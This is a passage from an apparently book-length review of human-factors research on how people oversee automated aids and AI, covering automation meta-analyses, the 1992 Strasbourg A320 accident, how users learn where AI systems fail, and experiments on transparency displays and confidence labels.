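A meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested part of this argument by comparing more and less automated versions of the same task. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at one of the four stages, from gathering information to carrying out an action, or if it also took over a later stage. They calculated rank correlations between the degree of automation and people's results, on a scale from −1 to +1.

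People and machines together did better in routine work when there was more automation (average correlation +0.51). When the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, those who had worked with more automation did worse (−0.34). They also tended to have less awareness of the situation (−0.29) and a lower workload (−0.24), though the results for both were inconsistent across studies.

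The trade-off was sharper when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In experiments that compared the two kinds of system, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Only six experiments made the comparison, and not all of them measured what happened after a breakdown, so the second figure is fragile. Still, it suggests that in the vehicle task, a Recommender that scored the vehicles and left the planner to pick one might keep her better prepared to work without it than one that picked for her.

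Most of the participants were students, and the researchers had to code results as significant or not because many of the original papers didn't report effect sizes. More importantly, a wrong recommendation is different from a complete breakdown, in which the person has to resume the work. When a recommendation is wrong, the system seems to be working normally, and the person has to notice that it isn't. The meta-analysis is good evidence that automation can leave people less ready to take over, but only indirect evidence about whether they will catch bad advice.

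### From producing to evaluating

Much of this should apply to generative AI, since someone who asks a language model for a report judges the report instead of writing it. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) describe this as a shift from production to evaluation and compare it with what happened to pilots and plant operators. Much of their evidence comes from studies of programmers using assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they work.

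Those programmers often spent a long time reviewing suggestions. In an experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues, people using Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than people using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. Some had trouble finding bugs in the generated code because they had no intuition about where to look. This is similar to Bainbridge's point about awareness, since programmers learn how a program works by writing it and need that understanding when something goes wrong.

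Barke and colleagues found that programmers faced with many suggestions scanned them for keywords or structures they expected to see. Scanning takes less effort than a full check but is also less likely to reveal an error. It might well catch code that solves the wrong problem, but it is much less likely to catch code that looks right and has a wrong number in it.

The review by Simkute and colleagues set out to explain why people lose productivity, but it acknowledges other studies that found large gains in programming, writing, law and consulting. The programming studies are from 2022 and 2023. Coding tools have since gone from suggesting a few lines to writing whole programs, so the old speed comparisons are of little use for judging current tools. Users still need to evaluate the code these tools produce, and there is now much more of it.

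Checking can also use up the time that the tool saves. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, analysed more than 120 articles and 62 Reddit threads in which designers of apps and websites discussed AI. Most were optimistic about handing over repetitive work, but one wrote that the time-saving argument "goes out the window" with "having to verify". People who post online aren't a representative sample, and nobody timed their work.

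Suppose a summary takes 40 minutes to write by hand, and a language model produces one in 2 minutes. If a full check takes 30 minutes, using the model saves 8 minutes. If a full check takes 45 minutes, using the model takes 7 minutes longer than writing by hand, and only people who don't check properly save time. Anyone with a deadline or a manager who expects the faster pace is then under pressure to skip the check, however serious the errors could be.

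Often it is best to check only part of the output. If the planner asks a language model to plan the whole coastal search, she can apply the rule to each part of the plan separately. A wrong fuel stop could strand a vehicle, and checking the stops against a map takes a few minutes, so they are worth checking. Checking the introduction for clumsy sentences isn't worth her time. This only works if she knows which parts could do damage, and someone new to the job may not. She may also be unable to recognise an error when she sees one, in which case more checking won't help much.

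For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information, about how much critical thinking they do when they use generative AI at work. The workers gave 936 examples of using it. Those who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

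The first result could reflect either complacency or good judgement. If people are more confident in the AI on tasks that it does well, then under the rule they should check those tasks less. The second result could also reflect good judgement, because people who know a subject are better at finding errors in it and so gain more from each check. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often the outputs were wrong and how much harm the errors caused.

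The survey also relied on what people remembered and chose to report. Someone who skimmed a draft may remember reviewing it, and someone who checked a figure out of habit may not think of that as critical thinking. Most workers would be reluctant to admit passing on an AI's answer unread. Records of behaviour, such as whether users open the cited sources or run the code, would be better evidence of how often people check. Researchers would still need to compare those records with the errors people caught, since opening the fuller display in the vehicle task did not make people's decisions more accurate.

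## Learning where the system fails

The planner could save a lot of time by checking only the recommendations most likely to be wrong, but she would have to know which ones those are. That knowledge is part of her mental model of the Recommender.

In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman (1983) warned that people's models of the devices they use tend to be incomplete, unstable and partly superstitious. He had watched people press the clear key on a calculator several times when once was enough. The habit made some sense because the extra presses took almost no effort and spared people from remembering how each calculator worked. Rouse and Morris (1986), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, defined mental models as what allows people to describe a system, explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. Catching errors depends mostly on prediction. A planner with only a rough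 idea of how the Recommender adds up its scores can still do well if she can tell when it will miss the rain.

To predict errors, she needs to know what information the system uses, what mode it is in and which cases it gets wrong. These kinds of knowledge overlap, so if she knows that the Recommender has no weather data, she can expect errors on wet routes before she has seen any.

### Which mode the system is in

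A mode is a setting that changes what a command does, as caps lock does on a keyboard. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods (1995) argued that keeping track of modes had become harder as cockpit automation gained more of them and began switching between some of them without a command from the crew. A pilot who remembers choosing a mode can't assume the aircraft is still in it.

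On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg at night. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, 87 of the 96 people on board died. Both pilots were new to the A320. The accident archive BAAA lists 162 hours on it for the captain and 61 for the copilot.

The crew could set the autopilot's descent as a vertical speed in feet per minute or as an angle in degrees. A single toggle switched between the two modes, according to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. The same part of the panel showed the number in both modes, with 3.3 degrees appearing as "3.3" and 3,300 feet per minute as "33".

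According to Adenot and Nehme's *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis*, the selected descent rate was 3,300 feet per minute, but a 3.3-degree approach needed only 800. At the speed where 800 feet per minute gives a 3.3-degree slope, 3,300 feet per minute gives a slope of more than 13 degrees.

In its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the Commission of Investigation "retained several theories", although short accounts of the accident often state as fact that the captain entered a descent rate in place of an angle. One theory was that the crew commanded the descent unintentionally because they were wrong about the autopilot's vertical mode. Adenot and Nehme describe two ways this might have happened. The captain may have forgotten to switch modes before dialling 3.3, or he may have meant to stay in vertical speed mode and dialled 3.3 out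 of habit, because it was the figure from his approach briefing. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111* also lists a fault in the autopilot's control unit among the official hypotheses, marked "very improbable".

The two human explanations involve different mistakes. A captain who forgot to switch was wrong about the mode, which is mode confusion in the strict sense. One who dialled the briefed figure out of habit may have known the mode. Better training about modes would help the first captain more than the second, but a clearer display could help both notice the result. Under either explanation, the Commission of Investigation was sensible to recommend showing the target value on the main flight display and changing the control panel so that nobody could mistake a vertical speed for an angle.

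### Explaining the rules beforehand

The students in the ship experiments by Pharmer and colleagues had learned the navigation rule of turning right and passing behind the other ship. The aid, Caskade, sometimes advised them to turn left. In an earlier experiment by Wickens and colleagues, the aid had based its advice only on safety and efficiency, so anyone told to turn left could reasonably suspect that the advice did not account for the rule. For the new version, the researchers added the rule to the calculation and told the students so. Caskade scored each possible turn on three penalties of up to one point each, for passing too close, straying off course and breaking the rule, and recommended the turn with the lower total.

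Students followed 61 per cent of Caskade's correct advice to turn left, up from 48 per cent in the earlier experiment, and 68 per cent of its wrong advice, down from 85 per cent. If the explanation caused both changes, it had the effect a designer would want.

The comparison is weak because the students came from two separate experiments, and the researchers had changed the aid's calculation as well as the instructions. The paper also reports its results inconsistently. Its introduction says that people in the earlier experiment followed 63 per cent of left-turn advice, which would mean no improvement, although the two figures may count different trials. It says in one place that students steered more safely than before, and in another that they did not. A better test would give everyone the same aid and explain its rules to only half of them.

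The second ship experiment did compare two groups using the same aid, but it tested confidence ratings instead. Half of the 56 students saw how confident Caskade was in each recommendation. This could have spared them learning which cases to doubt, but the researchers found no benefit. Students with the ratings followed 76 per cent of the correct advice, and those without followed 75 per cent. Students with the ratings also followed more of the wrong advice, 61 per cent compared with 51, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

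The ratings may have varied too little to be useful. They all fell between 65 and 80 per cent, although Caskade was never wrong on easy problems and was wrong on about two in five difficult ones. A student who saw a rating of 78 per cent could not tell from it that advice with that rating was never wrong. Students also got feedback after every turn, so both groups could learn that Caskade was often wrong on difficult problems. The result casts more doubt on this display than on confidence ratings in general.

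### Simple failures are easier to learn

Most people have to learn from experience where a system fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines how well people learn the division between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong, which the paper calls the system's *error boundary*.

Participants played an online game in which objects of different shapes, colours and sizes passed along an assembly line. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective, and the player could accept its answer or press a button that found the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents and pressing the button earned nothing. The game assigned defects at random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. They could learn only when to trust Marvin, which might, for example, be wrong about every small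 circle.

On average, players got better with practice. One player first learned to reject Marvin's answers on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She worked out that the colour didn't matter only after about 45 rounds.

Players earned less when Marvin had two separate weaknesses, such as red squares and small circles, than when it had one. They also tended to earn less when each object had more visible features, because they had more possible patterns to consider.

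Players found inconsistent failures even harder to learn. When Marvin failed on 70 or 85 per cent of the objects in its weak area and never outside it, players gradually improved. When it failed on 85 per cent of the objects there and on 15 per cent of the other objects, they hardly improved, and only about half of them made the best choice in a given round. Part of the reason may be that they had less to gain. Accepting an answer outside the weak area always earned 4 cents if Marvin never failed there, but only 1 cent on average if it sometimes did, because each failure lost the player 16 cents.

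These conditions favored learning, because players found out immediately whether they had been right and could buy a perfect answer whenever they had doubts. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, which probably also removed some who tried and failed to learn. It is plausible that people generally learn simple and consistent failures more easily, but few studies have tested this directly. The 2026 conference paper *Navigating AI Errors* still describes comparisons of different error patterns as rare.

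If the lesson holds, a less accurate system can be the better choice. If a Recommender fails on 12 per cent of missions and every failure happens in rain, the planner can check the missions in rain and accept the rest. If it fails on 8 per cent with no visible pattern, she has no reason to check one mission before another.

### When an update moves the failures

A user who has learned where a system fails can lose that advantage when the developer improves the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is 95 per cent accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She has stopped checking the predictions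 for these patients, so she accepts the wrong ones.

The researchers measure how far an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

Suppose Marvin is right on 80 objects in 100, and a player knows exactly which 20 to reject. An update then makes it right on 85, but the player keeps to her old habits. The payments from the game give these invented results:

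| | Marvin right (of 100) | Compatibility | Player's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | – | $3.20 |
| After, with all 15 errors among the old 20 | 85 | 100% | $3.20 |
| After, with all 15 errors in new places | 85 | 81% | $0.20 |

In the last row, the player checks 20 objects that Marvin now gets right and accepts 15 that it gets wrong. She would earn more, $1.00, if she ignored what she knew and accepted everything.

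The researchers tested this with a milder change. Halfway through a game of 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent. For some players the errors shrank to part of the old pattern, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares only, and these players earned more. For others the update introduced new errors, and they earned less than players whose Marvin never improved. Their results settled as they learned the new pattern, so they might have earned more with the update in a longer game. But they lost money while they were learning, and in a hospital patients would be harmed during that time.

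Ordinary training can produce this problem. The researchers trained two simple kinds of classifier to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The versions trained on more data did better overall, but they got right only 40 to 76 per cent of the cases the earlier versions had got right. Most real updates are probably less drastic than a 25-fold increase in data. The researchers also found that developers could reduce the problem by adding a penalty for new errors during training. Up to a point this lowered accuracy only slightly, but beyond that, preventing more new errors meant accepting lower overall accuracy.

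### Looking for faults on purpose

A developer could also teach users about a system's faults before they rely on it. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. An AI gave advice and highlighted the words that most influenced its advice. The AI was right on 8 of the 10 reviews in each batch.

Between two such batches, three groups of participants debugged the AI on eight reviews. They decided whether its advice was right, corrected the highlighting where they thought it was misleading, and then saw what they had missed. A fourth group judged eight reviews without debugging. The researchers expected people who had found faults to know better when to rely on the AI.

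They found no such improvement. Accuracy fell from 67 to 63 per cent among people who did the exercise. When participants' first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to its answer 30 per cent of the time, down from 38. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own 61 per cent of the time, down from 64, although that rate should have risen if they had become better at spotting bad advice. Only the fall in accuracy was statistically significant. Changes in reliance also did not differ significantly between the four groups, so some of the decline may have had nothing to do with debugging.

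The design of the exercise may explain the disappointing result. The AI was wrong on half of the debugging reviews, compared with a fifth of the others, which could have led people to underestimate its accuracy. Participants in the study as a whole already thought it was right on only about 6 reviews in 10. More importantly, the researchers chose at random which debugging reviews would have wrong advice, so the eight reviews could show people that the AI made mistakes but probably not where to expect them. An exercise built around one recurring fault, such as the Recommender missing the rain, would be a fairer test of whether finding faults helps.

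### Explanations and the feeling of understanding

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza and colleagues (2013) asked how much an explanation must contain for people to understand a system. They distinguished soundness, how truthful an explanation is, from completeness, how much of the system it covers. For example, saying only that the Recommender counts travel time and fuel is sound but incomplete, while saying that it weighs everything on the map is unsound because it is false.

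In their study, 17 people used a music recommender with explanations that varied in soundness and completeness. Completeness helped people understand the system more than soundness did, and people given more complete explanations were also more likely to think them worth the effort. Explanations that simplified too much required more mental effort, and people trusted them less. The study was small and measured how well people understood the recommender, so it can't show that they would have caught more errors. Still, the result makes sense for the planner, because a short, true description that leaves out the weather is of little use to her.

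People are poor judges of whether they have understood. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how each one worked, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was stronger for how things work than for facts or for procedures such as recipes, perhaps because people mistake being able to see a device's parts for knowing how they work together.

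AI explanations can produce the same illusion. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik and colleagues (2021) gave people without technical training explanations of how much each factor had raised or lowered a single prediction. In two studies, with 40 and 107 participants, people felt they understood the AI less well after the researchers tested their understanding.

The planner could make the same mistake. After reading twenty bar charts, she may feel that she knows the Recommender when she knows only twenty of its decisions. Asking her whether she understands it would mostly measure that feeling. A better test would be to show her a new mission and ask whether the Recommender will get it right, and why.

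### Guessing from one answer to the next

No user of a language model can try every kind of question, so people have to guess how it will do on new ones from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. In each, a person estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 standard test tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

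For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimate. Mistakes tended to change people's minds more than correct answers did, especially mistakes on easy questions. This would be a sensible way to judge a person, because someone who gets an easy question wrong is unlikely to know much about harder subjects.

The problems that language models fail on aren't always the ones people would find hardest. Llama-2, a model released in 2023, correctly worked out which position a footballer called Claire was playing after several players had swapped places. People who saw this answer raised their estimate of the chance that the model would solve an almost identical problem about Alice, but it failed.

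A more capable model can therefore do more damage. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user would reasonably trust the second model with all of mathematics and get wrong answers in single-variable calculus.

The researchers tested this by scoring eight language models on how well their right and wrong answers matched people's expectations. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored best when errors and missed opportunities counted equally, but worst when errors counted so heavily that a user would need to be 99 per cent sure of an answer before relying on the model. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

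The ranking at the strict setting is less reliable than this suggests, because all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, and the researchers estimated people's beliefs with a small program trained on the survey, using 500 sampled pairs of questions. The fact that all the scores were low is more informative. At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt wrong answers, so a score of about 0.38 means that people gave a wrong answer roughly a 62 per cent chance of being right, whichever model it came from.

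Newer models have since replaced all eight, and people have had more practice with chatbots. Vafa and colleagues expected that people's guesses might change over time, and they tested only guesses based on a single answer. The exact scores therefore can't be used to judge current models. People's habit of judging a model as they would a person seems more likely to last, because it comes from long experience with other people.

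### Models that change every few months

Developers now replace language models so often that a detailed list of a model's failures soon goes out of date. In Marvin's game, players had 75 rounds to learn a new pattern and found out at once when they were wrong. Chatbot users rarely get that kind of feedback. They may keep checking the arithmetic an old model got wrong while accepting the legal citations the new one invents.

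Developers could help by telling users what has changed. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. For the Recommender, the developer might write that it often misses rain, and revise this description with each update. Writing such descriptions for a language model is much harder, because nobody can list all the kinds of work people will give it.

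Users can also test an update on their own work. A lawyer might keep 30 old questions with answers she has verified, and ask each new version the same questions. She should include many that the old model got right, because she has probably stopped checking those tasks. The result is a rough compatibility score. A new version that gets all 30 right could still be wrong on as many as 1 in 10 similar questions, by a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three.

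After an update, a user's beliefs about what a chatbot can access should remain accurate more often than beliefs about where it makes mistakes. Whether it can open the user's files or search the web depends largely on the product around the model, and a user can often find out by looking. Which sums or citations it gets wrong depends on the model itself and can change suddenly. A stable mental model is therefore realistic for a narrow system whose developer keeps its failures in the same places. For a language model, a user can hope for a stable idea of what information it has and how to test it, but has to treat any belief about where it fails as provisional.

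## What transparency displays change in operators' decisions

A planner who can't predict which recommendations will be wrong can still check each one for mistakes if the display shows enough of how the Recommender reached it. Researchers have often tested this with the vehicle task, and many use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory to help decide what the display should show.

### Goals, reasons and outcomes

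Chen and colleagues (2014) based their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT model, on an older account of how people keep track of what is going on. In that account, by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, people perceive what is around them, understand what it means, and then project what will happen next. The SAT model matches each step with something an automated system can show. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, summarise the three levels roughly like this:

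- *Level 1, goals:* what the system is trying to do, and what is happening around it.
- *Level 2, reasons:* why the system recommends or does something.
- *Level 3, projected outcomes:* what should happen next, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain the prediction is.

For the coastal search, a Level 1 display might show that the Recommender is looking for the vehicle with the shortest journey. A Level 2 display would add the journey times the Recommender calculated and the weather it allowed for. A Level 3 display would add each vehicle's expected arrival time and the chance that it will be late.

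Designers normally add each level to the ones below it, so "high transparency" often means all three at once. This makes it hard to tell which level produced a result. The levels also classify information by kind, not by usefulness. A Level 2 display could list many reasons and still omit the one that would reveal a mistake.

### Finding the missing rain

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* compared a plain display, roughly Level 1, with a fuller one that combined all three levels. The plain display had a table of travel time, fuel consumption and discoverability, with larger rows for the measures that counted more. The fuller display also marked the better and poorer vehicle on each measure and added a bar graph for each.

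To check Plan A on the fuller display, the planner starts with the map, which has four yellow symbols for conditions such as rain or traffic. One to three of them lie on a vehicle's path, and she can ignore the rest. In the opening example, the rain symbol lies on Plan A's path, with a T for travel time and the figure +8.

She then looks for the same symbol above Plan A's bar in the travel-time graph. The bar reads 20, with nothing above it. If the Recommender had counted the rain correctly, the bar would read 28, with the symbol and a +8 above it. If the Recommender had mistakenly counted the rain as +3, the bar would read 23.

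A planner needs the map to interpret the gap above the bar, because rain that falls on neither route should also leave a gap. A planner who looks only at the graph sees 20 minutes for Plan A and 24 for Plan B, with a green border marking Plan A as better. The wrong plan therefore looks clearly better, even though the display also contains the information that exposes the mistake.

The operator doesn't need the graph to work out that Plan A takes 28 minutes. The map gives each vehicle's original scores and the effect of each condition, so she can calculate it herself, as participants did in their practice missions. With the plain display, she has to do this sum if she wants to check the advice. With the fuller display, she can check it more easily by comparing the symbols, or skip the check and accept the Recommender's sums. If participants did some of each, that would explain much of what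 the experimenters found.

### More right advice accepted, no more wrong advice rejected

Each of the 131 students completed 100 missions with each display. They accepted more of the correct advice with the fuller display. The gain was 0.70 standard deviations among students who saw no confidence labels and 0.57 among those who did, which are medium-sized effects. The rate at which students rejected wrong advice did not change.

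Sensitivity (d′) also rose, and students leaned more towards agreeing with the Recommender. As in the earlier worked example, both changes follow from a higher hit rate with no change in correct rejections.

Students also made correct decisions faster with the fuller display, found the work less demanding, and rated the system as more trustworthy and usable. But the researchers timed only correct decisions, and in most of these the students were probably accepting correct advice. The time saved may therefore come mainly from students accepting correct advice sooner.

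The fuller display therefore helped people who were rejecting good advice, but not those who were accepting wrong plans. Tatasciore and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled six experiments that compared the two kinds of display in the vehicle task. On average, the fuller display raised the hit rate and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and increased trust, but it did not raise the correct rejection rate. Because their own group ran all six experiments, using much the same task, the results show that the pattern is repeatable but not whether it applies to other kinds of work.

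More transparency has sometimes made operators' decisions worse. In an experiment on managing several uncrewed vehicles, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that with more transparency, participants rejected the automation's incorrect advice less often. They were also less able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice (lower sensitivity), so the result was not only due to a greater tendency to agree with the automation.

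*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers told participants how reliable the aid would be before each block of missions. Higher transparency helped people reject more of the wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. People may check how the aid reached its advice only when they expect to find a mistake. If so, this is a problem for designers, because organisations want to buy reliable systems.

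*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) measured checking more directly. Participants could verify the aid's advice with a calculator for a fee. With more transparency they verified less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. The researchers counted the drop in checking as a benefit because people saved effort and decided faster. That is a real benefit, but participants had replaced some of their own checks with a look at the aid's reasoning, which is a worse safeguard when that reasoning looks right but is wrong.

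### What low confidence means

A label showing the system's confidence might help the planner decide when to look closely. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the students saw such a label with every recommendation. They learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90 per cent confident and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent. Each label appeared on half the missions.

The researchers hoped that a "somewhat confident" label would prompt students to check the bar graphs, where the fuller display could help them most. When the label showed lower confidence, students took longer, found the mission more demanding, and rejected more of the wrong advice. But they also rejected more of the right advice, and their ability to tell the two apart stayed about the same. The fuller display did not change this. Over the whole experiment, students with labels did no better than students without them.

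In the study of in-flight icing mentioned at the start, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had found that pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow it when it was wrong than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. The main difference between the two tasks is that low-confidence advice was usually wrong in the icing task but still right more often than not in the vehicle task.

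The table shows how well a person would do without checking anything. It assumes that each level of confidence appears half the time and that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision. The even split between confidence levels was true of the vehicle task but is invented for the icing task.

| | High-confidence advice is right | Low-confidence advice is right | Right decisions if she follows all advice | Right decisions if she rejects all low-confidence advice |
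|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle task | 90% | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Icing task | 89% | 25% | 57% | 82% |

Following the same habit gains 25 points in one task and loses 10 in the other. The icing study doesn't show that pilots used the display to understand the aid's errors, because a rule of thumb would have been enough to produce their results.

The labels in the vehicle task could still have helped planners choose which missions to check. The "somewhat confident" half of the missions contained 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations, so a planner with time to check only half her missions should check those. But the students had only one task and up to 25 seconds for each mission, so they had little reason to ration their attention. The researchers point out that in earlier studies where graded warnings helped, participants also had a second task. They suggest testing confidence labels under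 those conditions, which seems right.

The experiment also made the confidence labels more reliable than they may be in practice. The researchers knew which recommendations were wrong, and assigned the labels so that low-confidence recommendations were wrong more often. A real aid that has failed to account for the rain would not show lower confidence as a result, because nothing in its calculation reflects the problem. If people relax when the aid shows high confidence, they will be least careful with this kind of mistake.

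### Taking the recommendation away

People might read the Recommender's working more carefully if there were no recommendation to agree with. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Each student completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without, with up to 60 seconds per mission. One group saw no extra information, another saw bars with the final scores, and a third also saw the weather symbols and the numbers behind each score.

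The system recommended the right vehicle on 82.5 per cent of missions. Its information contained an error on 35 per cent of missions, and half of those errors were too small to change the recommendation. After choosing a vehicle, students in the two groups with extra information had three seconds to say whether the information was accurate.

Students chose the right vehicle 89 per cent of the time with recommendations and 85 per cent without. They judged the information slightly less accurately when they had a recommendation, at 93 per cent compared with 94. This fits the idea that a recommendation makes people read less carefully, but the difference was only one percentage point and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). On these numbers, it would be a mistake to remove the recommendations.

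The paper also concludes that extra information improved choices only when it came with a recommendation. With recommendations, students who had the information chose better than those who didn't, by half a standard deviation. Without recommendations, there was no significant difference. But the direct test of whether recommendations changed the effect of the information was not significant either (p = 0.28). An effect that is significant in one condition but not in another may well be the same size in both, so the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the two separate results suggest.

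The students scored 93 per cent when judging whether the information was accurate. Always answering "accurate" would have scored 65 per cent, so they must have found most of the errors. This makes it unlikely that people in the other vehicle experiments missed errors because the display was unreadable. The students had more time than those people. They also had a reason to check that the others lacked, because they knew the question was coming and found out after each mission whether they had judged correctly.

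The group that saw the most information was also faster, taking 15.7 seconds over a correct decision compared with 19.9 for the group that saw only final scores, and found the work less demanding. These results make sense if the students were checking what the scores included. A planner who sees only a bar at 20 for Plan A has to redo the sum to find out whether it includes the rain, while one who can see the symbols only has to match them with the map. The extra detail saved effort but didn't make students significantly better at choosing vehicles or judging the information.

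The researchers label the final scores Level 2 and the numbers behind them Level 3. The labels could just as naturally be reversed, since one could call the numbers a reason and the score an outcome. Participants in two studies described as tests of Level 3 may therefore have seen quite different things.

### Letting operators choose the level

Two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues let people ask for the fuller display when they wanted it, but this did not improve accuracy. The option seemed sensible because people may look closely only when they have a reason to.

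In the first experiment, 73 students saw each mission for six seconds without the advice, and then chose a display. They could judge how hard the mission would be, but couldn't react to a recommendation that looked odd. In the second, 88 students could open the fuller display at any time, including when a recommendation looked odd. Average use was similar, at 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, but it varied widely between students. In the second experiment, 21 students never opened the fuller display and 12 opened it every time.

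Higher stakes made little difference to how often people asked for the fuller display. In the first experiment, students asked for it on 40 per cent of missions with larger financial penalties for mistakes and 37 per cent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the calculator experiment by Loft and colleagues, which used similar incentives, people checked more and rejected more wrong advice when the stakes were higher. Perhaps people who are worried about a mistake want to work out the answer themselves instead of reading more of the aid's reasoning. But the two experiments differed in other ways, so we can't tell from them whether this explanation is right.

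In the second experiment, the fuller display helped students only after practice. In the first block of 50 missions, they did equally well with every display. By the third block, those with the fuller display had higher hit rates than those with the plain one and were better at telling right advice from wrong. A short experiment could therefore underestimate how much a fuller display helps someone who uses it every day. Even in this experiment, there was no significant change in how often students rejected wrong advice.

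### A reason that helped, and a detail that didn't

The most encouraging evidence comes from a study in which Wright and colleagues asked people to supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles with the help of an automated agent called RoboLeader. When the convoy approached a possible danger, RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the person accepted or rejected it. Over three missions RoboLeader made 18 suggestions, 6 of them wrong. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from a commander, so they were much busier than the students in the vehicle task.

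In each of two experiments, the researchers divided 60 people among three versions of RoboLeader's messages. The first version only recommended a change of route. The second added a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third also showed how many hours ago the report of the danger had arrived.

| Message | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 (first experiment) | Right suggestions rejected, of 12 (first experiment) | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 (second experiment) |
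|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| With a reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| With a reason and the time of the report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

In the first experiment, giving people a reason for a suggestion raised the share of wrong suggestions they rejected from 46 to 81 per cent, while they accepted right suggestions about as often as before. The vehicle task showed the reverse pattern.

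The reason probably helped because people could compare it with the commander's messages, which sometimes reported that a danger had passed. An operator who read that RoboLeader suggested a detour because of a bomb, just after reading that the area was clear, could see that the suggestion was out of date. Without the reason, the operator would have had to remember which danger lay ahead and connect it with the message while watching the cameras.

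Adding the time of the report undid most of this gain. The more convincing explanation from Wright and colleagues is that people didn't know what to do with the information. Nobody had told them whether a four-hour-old report of a bomb was still reliable. The researchers also describe participants at one point as overwhelmed, and conclude that designers should be cautious about how much of an agent's reasoning they reveal. But the addition was only a few characters long, and people in this group did not report a higher workload than the others. The experiment is therefore better evidence against details that people can't interpret than against long explanations.

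People's trust ratings were a poor guide to how well they did. On a scale from 12 to 84, the group that caught the most errors gave the lowest average rating, 54.4, and the group that also saw the time of the report gave the highest, 61.6.

In the second experiment, the map also showed dangers on the proposed detour, and RoboLeader's reasons described how it had weighed the dangers on both routes. The differences between the three versions could now have been due to chance. People who saw only the recommendation accepted one in six wrong suggestions, compared with more than half in the first experiment. Better information about the roads seems to have helped about as much as the agent's reasons had in the first experiment, and people who had that information gained little from the reasons.

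That comparison is between separate experiments, and in the first, the researchers told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route. Anyone who believed this could accept an unnecessary detour without much worry, so some of what the researchers called complacency may have been a reasonable preference for caution. The rates might differ in a task where accepting wrong advice is plainly dangerous.

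### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Nearly all of these results come from people with at most a few hours' training. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes three studies with licensed nuclear operating crews in a simulator of a full power plant.

In the first two, the displays showed what the automation attached to particular parts of the plant was doing. This automation included controllers, protection systems and interlocks, which block an action until it is safe. An operator who doesn't know that an interlock is active may not understand why a valve won't open. Here transparency appeared to improve the crews' performance.

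In the third study, the automation took over whole operating procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing. The benefits did not reappear, possibly because a controller's state is a simple fact that explains what the operator sees, while a procedure is a series of decisions she has to follow as it unfolds. But the third study changed both the kind of automation and how the displays presented it, so we can't tell which change mattered.

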